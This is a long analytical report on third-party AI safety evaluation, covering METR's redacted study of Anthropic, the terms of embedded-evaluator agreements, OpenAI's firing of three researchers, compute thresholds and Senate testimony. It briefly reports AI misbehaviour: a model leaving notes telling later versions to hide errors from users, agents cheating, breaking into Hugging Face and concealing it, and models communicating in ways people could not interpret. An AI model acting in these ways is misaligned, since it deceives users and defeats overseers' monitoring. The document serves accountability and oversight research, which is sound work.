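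Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he called the redacted details commercially sensitive and said publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.

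His argument about the roadmap is reasonable. If METR had described which methods were speeding up Anthropic's research, competitors could have copied them, which would have increased the risk METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and the company was about to go public. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous to publish and how much was only commercially valuable.

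Other parts of the process also weaken the study. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached a conclusion. During this period, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

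### Two versions of one report

Access to Anthropic's documents let METR compare the company's public and private statements. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's best estimate in the private version was a factor just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it also wrote that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

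METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement that it was less than two was correct, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An outsider with only the public report could not have noticed this, which is one of the strongest arguments for letting evaluators read both versions.

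Whether the figure is slightly below or slightly above two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written commitment to add safeguards as its models become more capable, treats a doubling of the company's rate of progress as a warning sign if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the acceleration study, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

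In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had written in the filing for its share sale only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

Cotra may well be right, but the study doesn't establish it. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, while METR compared it with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR suspects that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 might have been unusually slow. If so, twice that rate could be less than twice the company's best earlier rate. An overall rate of 1.3 times, which would not have surprised METR, would also fall well short of a doubling. But some of the growth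 rates METR examined may have risen further in recent months, and benchmark scores have sometimes understated how much more useful a model had become.

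## On whose terms do outsiders get in and publish?

METR could study Anthropic's progress only because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public would see. Companies have set such terms since the first tests in 2023. The terms have become much better for outsiders, but the companies still choose whom to admit.

### From pilots to offices

Some people took METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude for an audit, so METR explained why it was not one. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements that left it with neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to influence a release. OpenAI also gave METR only earlier versions of GPT-4, which METR could not fine-tune. The released version could handle longer texts and solve problems better than the ones METR tested.

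Later, access usually meant a short period with a model just before its launch. In April 2025 METR complained that it had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and that the results might be less thorough than those for o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. A tight deadline tends to favour the company, because a tester who runs out of time finds fewer problems, and readers can take that to mean the model has fewer.

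OpenAI also reviewed outside testers' drafts before publication. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, it did this only to keep out proprietary or risky information, and it offered testers money or subsidised computing time regardless of their conclusions.

For METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, the company shared existing internal material, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. In March 2026 it went further, and a METR researcher spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems that monitor Anthropic's own agents (METR published a short account). METR's study of four companies, published in May, was also not tied to launch dates. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the study to be repeated periodically.

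That summer, OpenAI let outside researchers into its offices under close supervision. METR staff and a Redwood Research employee working for METR spent six days there studying the Hugging Face attack, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the stricter conditions of a separate three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring. METR and Redwood sent one researcher each, who were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted, though they had been able to do so in some earlier evaluations. Readers therefore couldn't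 tell whether a thin passage reflected few findings or heavy redaction.

### Why testing the finished model comes too late

Most of the early testing examined finished or nearly finished models. By the end of September 2026, Apollo Research was arguing that no amount of such testing could have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. When an evaluator receives a model shortly before launch, the company's own staff have already been running it for some time, and it may have done damage in that period.

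Apollo's other reason concerns what the evidence can show. It wants a developer to establish four claims about a model, which Mowshowitz quotes from the plan for its work at OpenAI:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
- If the model reasoned about doing it, the developer would be able to detect the reasoning.

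Someone who has only the finished model can test the second claim, and perhaps part of the fourth. For the others, an evaluator needs the rewards the model received in training, records of what employees used it for, and the systems that were supposed to catch it. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised later versions of itself to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator could have found those notes in the training records, but a tester with only the finished model would have had to provoke something similar, and the model might have recognised the test.

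The argument is persuasive, but Apollo says little in its posts about one drawback. Any competent group can test a released model and check what the first evaluator reported. But only the company has the training records, so nobody outside can repeat an assessment of them. That assessment would be a stronger test, but readers would have to take its results on trust. Apollo also has a commercial interest, since it intends to carry out these assessments itself.

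The companies object instead that training records show how they build their models. In 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes control over publication as the main point of disagreement in the talks, because the facts companies most want to protect can also matter for judging a model's risks.

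### What Anthropic agreed with METR

On 14 October 2026 METR proposed terms for evaluators at any developer. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

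Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. The written terms are a large change from those of METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration, which began two months before the announcement and in which Anthropic could remove any non-public information. How much better the new terms are will depend on how narrowly Anthropic interprets its own categories.

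Anthropic is creating three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without Anthropic's approval, on the same redaction terms as METR. Those at the lowest level receive less information, investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review, which gives evaluators at that level a reason to make a good impression.

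Evaluators must also be independent of Anthropic, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR meets this condition if the free tokens it gets from Anthropic don't count as funding.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look more independent than it is, because a bank does not choose its inspectors or negotiate what they may see, and it cannot ask them to leave. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, welcomed the step but argued that six people with an employee's access would also have as much to read as an employee, and would spend most of their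 time keeping up. METR's study of the acceleration took eleven weeks for a single question, so he is probably right that a lot will go unexamined.

Customer data and legally privileged information are off limits, which is hardly controversial. The third exclusion, model architecture (a model's internal design), is more of a problem. Anthropic considers the risk of architecture leaks high, but the design also affects whether people can read a model's reasoning, which evaluators rely on heavily. Three safety researchers at OpenAI had been warning the company about this effect when it dismissed them.

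### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. According to the first reports, OpenAI accused the three of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI has not named the organisation, but Korbak says the company told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR.

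OpenAI said in a statement that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described in public (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It denied that their safety concerns played any part in the firings.

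OpenAI suspected the three of leaking its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher, according to a later Wall Street Journal story that also ran in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set their chats with this person to auto-delete. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the researcher was Ryan Greenblatt, who works at Redwood, not METR. The inquiry began after a September article about GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly has a design that improves performance but makes its reasoning less visible.

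The researchers deny leaking anything, and they report different explanations from the company. Korbak says he received his verbally and without details, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company objected to her opening an executive's inbox. She says she had once needed access to it for her work and could not get the IT department to remove that access afterwards. All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

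Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from what either side has published. The deleted messages are consistent with a leak, but also with the habits of people who worry about security. The three explanations may differ because they were pretexts, or because the three people broke different rules. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not publishing evidence about former employees, and it has dismissed a researcher over a disputed leak before, Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. METR declined to comment.

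The effect on outside evaluation doesn't depend much on who is right. An evaluator inside a company needs employees to say where the problems are, and Wang, quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, fears that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". In their letter to OpenAI, the three researchers asked it to keep its promise on embedded evaluators and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside groups. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

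### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two are research groups that study how models behave and what happens inside them.

Apollo is sending six people for four months to test the four claims. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run yet, including any that the company's own tests missed, and has a preliminary agreement to assess the monitoring systems too. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

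| | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI and Apollo, November 2026 | OpenAI and METR, Transluce and Goodfire, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions? | METR, within Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | The agreement, which lists four claims | METR sets its own priorities within one training run. The agreements give Transluce and Goodfire specific jobs |
| What can the evaluator see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and architecture | Selected models and unfinished versions, training data, rewards, monitoring records and approved staff | METR: unfinished versions, training records and monitoring records for that run |
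| How long? | No end date reported | Four months | No length reported |
| Who may redact what? | Anthropic, in narrow categories | OpenAI, any confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI, confidential information |
| May the evaluator say that something is missing? | Yes, and it may dispute the redaction | Yes, and it may explain how this affects its conclusions | No terms reported |
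| Who can end it? | No clause reported | No clause reported | No clause reported |

The blank last row matters because, if a company could end an arrangement at short notice, the evaluator would have that in mind whenever it drafted unfavourable findings.

Critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who has worked at METR and founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the agreements are narrow in scope, that apparently only two of the four groups can really talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her asking people to imagine being an "employee" who may discuss company information only with pre-approved colleagues. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants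 to quietly walk back".

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If an engineer who was not selected wants to tell Apollo that her team saw a warning sign during training and carried on, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. She therefore cannot raise the matter in confidence. If she was selected, Apollo can publish what she said only if it finds independent evidence or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal but not what she said.

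There are decent reasons for such rules. An engineer can be mistaken, and a published rumour about a company's safety would be hard to correct. With a list of approved contacts, staff also know whom they can safely talk to, which the dismissed researchers had wanted OpenAI to make clear. But METR had asked for private interviews, and few employees are likely to put their names forward so soon after the dismissals.

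OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the September White House accord but did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He still welcomed the agreements, since nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them.

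The criticism is right about the pledge. Unlike an employee, Apollo needs the company's permission to question its staff. The agreements better address Apollo's own argument about training, because Apollo and METR will both see unfinished versions of models and the records of how OpenAI trained them. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step. Apollo has more freedom to describe what is missing than METR and Redwood had in the summer.

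Goodfire's agreement has less to do with outside scrutiny. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although some will also be published. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### Keeping secrets and keeping access

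Companies would not let METR in unless its staff could keep secrets, so METR has strict confidentiality rules. Its six confidentiality levels run from public to "internally siloed". When a company gives it an unreleased model, METR invents an animal name for the model, such as "playful-panda", and its staff use the name even when everyone present knows which model it is. Only the researchers on that evaluation can see the model's output. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

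Under METR's rules, staff should not confirm that METR *lacks* access to a model, because a journalist who asked about every company in turn could work out which one had given it access. They should not bet on public prediction markets about things they might have inside knowledge of, or comment on companies on the basis of non-public information. They may say that a company's safety policy lacks a part METR recommends, but should not say, outside official communications, that no company has a model close to being able to do some task.

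That rule makes sense, since an offhand remark by someone with inside access could move share prices or give away an unreleased product. But it also puts the tightest limits on the people who know most. When METR published its study of Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra made the strongest public claim about it of anyone at METR, that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold, but she had not seen the unredacted evidence. The rule is also a reason not to read much into METR's silence about the dismissals at OpenAI. METR presumably knows what Korbak told it, but its rules would forbid it to reveal this, whether the information helped him or OpenAI.

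It is harder to say how depending on voluntary access affects METR's criticism. So far, METR has not visibly suffered for criticizing companies. Four months after METR complained about the time it had for o3, OpenAI gave it four weeks with GPT-5. Anthropic gave METR an office five months after METR had criticized its employee survey in detail, and OpenAI signed a new agreement less than three months after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. A company that ended METR's access after a critical report would also have to explain why, at a time when politicians and journalists are paying attention.

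But METR did publish in these cases. Nobody can see the criticism an evaluator decided not to make, and METR has admitted leaving out some unflattering claims. A company can also respond more quietly than by expelling an evaluator, such as by offering a narrower question next time, approving fewer interviews, or giving the work to another group. OpenAI now has four groups to choose from, and an evaluator that refuses poor terms may find that a rival has accepted them. More evaluators would normally mean more independent judgements, as Apollo's founders hoped in 2023, but they also give the companies more bargaining power.

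In an early statement, METR said that how far it went into third-party evaluation would depend partly on whether governments made access compulsory. If they did, a company could no longer respond to an unwelcome report by refusing access next time, though reports would still need redactions or codenames.

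## How did the findings enter policy debate?

Lawmakers and officials often cite METR, Epoch AI and Apollo Research. It is harder to show that they used a finding to reach a decision, and harder still to show that they would have decided differently without it. By that last standard, the groups' clearest success was METR's help in persuading frontier companies to write their own safety policies. One of those companies has since dropped the strictest promise in its policy.

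### Drawing a line in FLOP

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a higher threshold, telling companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same figure in SB 53, a law on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September.

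Regulators favor training-compute thresholds partly because a company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. A high threshold also applies mainly to companies that can afford to comply. However, *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that the US threshold was arbitrary and that more efficient training methods weaken the link between compute and capability.

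Epoch AI's best-known counts of models above these compute thresholds date from 2025, too late to have determined where the thresholds were set, but they show how differently the two worked. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 had already passed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. The first model it estimated to be above the executive order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order.

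In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) predicted that the lower threshold would lead the EU to regulate far more companies than it had anticipated. He reasoned that very few American companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but many companies had spent more than $10 million, and he guessed that the French start-up Mistral was one of them.

The 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list come from 12 developers, including Mistral, Huawei and the oil company Saudi Aramco. The drafters of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a guide to complying with the Act, had assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in *AI Act Documents*. Twelve is within that range, though some of the 12 may not offer their models in Europe, and Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models belonged on the list.

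The number of models will be harder to manage. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), researchers first projected the largest training run of each year from spending on hardware, the price of chips and the length of runs. They then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one much as they had been since 2010, with an adjustment for how many companies compete near the top. This gave three scenarios for the 10^26 line:

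| Scenario | Cost of the largest hardware cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by early 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

The projection covers only notable, publicly known models and counts each large training run once, however many products a company builds on it. A regulator that treated every product as a separate model would count more. The median scenario assumes that the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the compute of today's largest run would equal a tenth of the compute of the largest run about 18 months later. Epoch's researchers concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

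Epoch AI does not lobby, but it reserves the right to point out a policy's consequences, which is about as close as it comes to giving advice. Its own example is that keeping a compute-based rule narrow requires raising its threshold.

Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, has gone further in a personal capacity, in a study written with Lennart Heim, another of Epoch's founders, and two others for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend using a compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with regular reviews. They also propose that companies notify the Commission when they commit resources to a training run, before using them. They admit that compute is becoming a worse guide to capability, partly because newer models do more of their computation while answering questions,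 and that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. The study carries disclaimers that it does not represent the views of the Commission or its contributors' employers.

EU officials have used this kind of work. The Joint Research Centre assembled a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced the study and gave input on the European Commission's guidelines for developers. In its answers to common questions about the Act, the Commission relies on Epoch for its estimate that a training run at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

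But the threshold has not changed. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 FLOP, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. There is a reasonable case for delay, because a company planning a large training run needs to know which duties will apply to the resulting model, and raising the threshold could release the company from duties for models that people still use. Epoch's projections made the problem easier to see, but they could not determine how much weight to give predictability.

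### The policies companies wrote for themselves

In September 2023 ARC Evals, soon to become METR, proposed that AI companies adopt "responsible scaling policies". A company would state which capabilities it could not yet handle safely, test for them as it trained larger models, and stop if a model reached them before the safeguards were ready. The proposal depended on evaluations, because a company without a test for a dangerous capability would not know when to stop. It therefore created demand for the kind of work ARC Evals did.

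Anthropic published the first such policy that month. Its announcement credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired the policy, unusually direct evidence that an outside group changed a company's decision. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR now says that it prototyped the approach and that many developers have adopted policies built on the idea.

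METR's influence on the later companies is harder to separate from other pressures. They could copy Anthropic's policy, and the British government had asked companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks that defined intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. METR's proposal had become an international commitment within eight months, though nobody could enforce it.

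Legislators then made part of the idea compulsory. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU's code of practice asks developers to write one and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. But under the California law, each company sets its own limits and can rewrite the framework later, provided it publishes the new version with its reasons.

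In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy, which had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The newsletter Transformer covered the change in *The end of voluntary pauses*.

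A pledge that lapses when a competitor is close offers little protection in a race between companies at nearly the same level. The original proposal was meant for exactly the times when a company has a lot to lose by stopping. There is some reason for the change, since if one company stops and its rivals don't, the world may get the same dangerous models slightly later from companies that take less care.

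The new policy did benefit METR because it relies on regular risk reports, such as the August 2026 report that METR compared with its unredacted version. Outsiders can therefore check more of Anthropic's reasoning than they could in 2023, but the policy makes a weaker promise about what happens if that reasoning is wrong.

### A graph for busy policymakers

METR's time horizon graph has reached a wider audience than any of the policies. Fox calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers. The report is a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments set it up after the 2023 summit to inform policy without recommending any. The graph's inclusion is a sign of scientific standing and puts it in front of officials, but doesn't commit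 anyone to act.

Fox suggests that a policymaker with time for only one indicator should choose METR's. He advises watching the slope of the curve more than its latest point, and METR also considers its evidence for the slope stronger. Using the older doubling time of seven months, he projects that AI systems will handle week-long tasks in 2028, month-long ones in 2029 and year-long ones in 2031.

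His summary is less careful than the rest of the article. He writes that the best models can solve tasks that take people eight hours or more, and explains only further down that they succeed half the time. He does mention the large measurement errors and the focus on software, but a minister who read only the opening would think an agent can be trusted with a day's work.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes companies that automate their own research and lose control of the resulting AI. One of its two methods for forecasting when the first superhuman AI programmer would appear extended METR's trend and allowed for growth to speed up. The following month, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. The Trump administration nevertheless went on to oppose state regulation of AI, so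 Vance's having read the scenario doesn't show that it changed policy.

The same kind of evidence can also reassure people. Meserole (2026) told Congress in June that the impressive results of the newest models did not reflect a sudden jump. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that gave Apollo a grant. He cited a forecast by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn and three co-authors, who predicted in early 2025 that the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within about a year. Meserole said they were largely right.

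An accurate forecast does support his point that the models were on trend, but it does not make the trend reassuring. Three months later, Hobbhahn himself told senators that the trend was alarming. Benchmark scores are also an imperfect guide to real work, since project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed SWE-bench's tests.

### Advice in private, testimony in public

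Some of the groups' influence on governments is not visible to the public. METR and Epoch do paid work for the European AI Office. METR also belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force and to a research consortium run by the US standards agency, NIST.

Contracts like these may matter more than citations, because officials who pay for a method probably intend to use it. The European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, with one part devoted to evaluating AI agents. It still describes its regulatory thinking about agents as preliminary. The advice it receives is mostly private, so outsiders cannot trace a particular rule to a particular adviser.

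Public consultations leave a better record but are not much easier to interpret. METR was one of some 10,000 respondents to the White House's 2025 request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The plan, published that July, called for an "AI evaluations ecosystem". METR would have welcomed that, as would many other respondents, so the call is hard to trace to METR's submission.

The most visible advice came at a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September 2026. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired it, had written to OpenAI three weeks earlier about the attack on Hugging Face. According to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), he said that "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted his inquiry and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details. METR and Redwood's report had come out two weeks before his letter and may well have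 been the evidence he meant, though Reuters does not say so.

Hobbhahn and METR's president, Chris Painter, are on the witness list in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation, according to Hawley. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports Painter's account that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that the agents that cheated spent days trying to hide it. Painter told the senators that breaking into Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal.

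Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter asked companies and the federal government to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and incidents in which agents misbehave. Painter also warned that agents do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use other AI systems to watch them.

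Hobbhahn asked for independent evaluations throughout a model's development, stronger monitoring in training, testing and use, and measures to keep models' reasoning readable. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in ways that people could not clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months", meaning that researchers had already seen this in an OpenAI model the year before. He added that they had no reliable solution.

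Senators had good reason to weigh this advice carefully. Apollo sells evaluations and a monitoring product called Watcher, so its chief executive was recommending things his company offers. Kokotajlo (2026), who holds one of Apollo's mission seats, put the chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50% in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. The three witnesses gave related warnings and knew each other well, so their agreement counted for less than it would have if they had been independent. This doesn't make the warnings wrong, and Painter's figures came from an investigation inside OpenAI.

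Some of Hobbhahn's evidence also came from the companies, including Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research, up from under 1% in February. Without their own access to the relevant records, groups that exist to check companies may have to cite the companies' own figures.

Several senators backed Painter's call for more public reporting, according to Krishnan. Hawley cared most about liability and wanted AI developers to pay for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers do. METR's work supplied the best-documented example at the hearing, which ended with no agreement on what to do next.

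### Numbers without advice, and advice

Epoch, unlike Apollo, stays neutral in its dealings with governments, so people who disagree with each other can use its figures. A minister who wants a higher EU threshold can cite its projections, and so can a critic who thinks compute thresholds do not work at all. But nobody at Epoch has the job of pressing for a decision, so officials can agree with a projection and leave the rule unchanged. Sevilla's study for the Commission's science service also shows that a neutral organisation can have less neutral staff. The disclaimers deal with the formal problem, but readers who know Sevilla's job will probably still associate the study with Epoch.

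Apollo Research treats advocacy as part of its work. Between 29 September and 1 October 2026, around the day of the hearing, it published three posts arguing for embedded evaluators, with proposed principles and a list of the access evaluators need. OpenAI signed its agreement with Apollo within seven weeks. Apollo probably influenced the terms of the agreement more than the decision to sign it, since Dario Amodei and Altman had both backed embedded evaluators before the posts appeared, and Apollo's four claims about training and internal use became the basis of the agreement.

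METR falls between the two. It recommends practices for companies and evaluators, and it proposed the policies that later became law in part. But when it briefed senators, it mostly described its findings.

### The case against binding rules

Officials who resisted regulation had arguments of their own, and not all of them doubted that AI is dangerous.

Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. He wrote in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a serious objection to any compute threshold, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold and mostly requires companies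 to disclose information.

The Trump administration's objection was mainly economic and strategic. The president revoked Biden's order as a barrier to innovation, and in December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws, arguing that 50 different sets of rules would make compliance difficult, especially for start-ups. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, quotes the administration's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". She sees the administration's later interest in reviewing models before release as a significant shift, but thinks a review without consequences would not be oversight.

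Senators at the September hearing discussed whether China would also limit AI. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, who wanted to keep developing AI while strengthening safeguards. The Democrat Gary Peters worried that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits. Gallego doubted that China would refuse them, asking why a government that tightly restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents loose in its economy.

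Ernst's argument has force against a pause but much less against audits or a duty to report incidents, which need not slow a company much. METR's evidence doesn't settle the matter, because fast progress is a reason to want safeguards and, for someone who fears a Chinese lead, also a reason not to stop.

Opinion in Congress had already begun to shift, though research was not the immediate cause. In early September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced he was leaving the industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly. The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* describes a broader reaction than earlier warnings had drawn, including from lawmakers who seldom address AI. Republican Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, pointed to legislation on "catastrophic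 risks". The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was already writing a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules the same week.

An insider's resignation and a series of break-ins seem to have drawn more attention from lawmakers in a few weeks than METR's published measurements of these risks had in years. But lawmakers then turned to METR to find out what had happened at Hugging Face.

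### Outside evaluators enter the rules

In late September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump. They promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied at a hearing that companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

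California and Illinois have both passed laws on AI audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two in California in September. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ the evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the standards law around the time Newsom's office announced the signing. Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether to require embedded evaluators at the companies with the most powerful systems, and whether to define what counts as an adequate audit.

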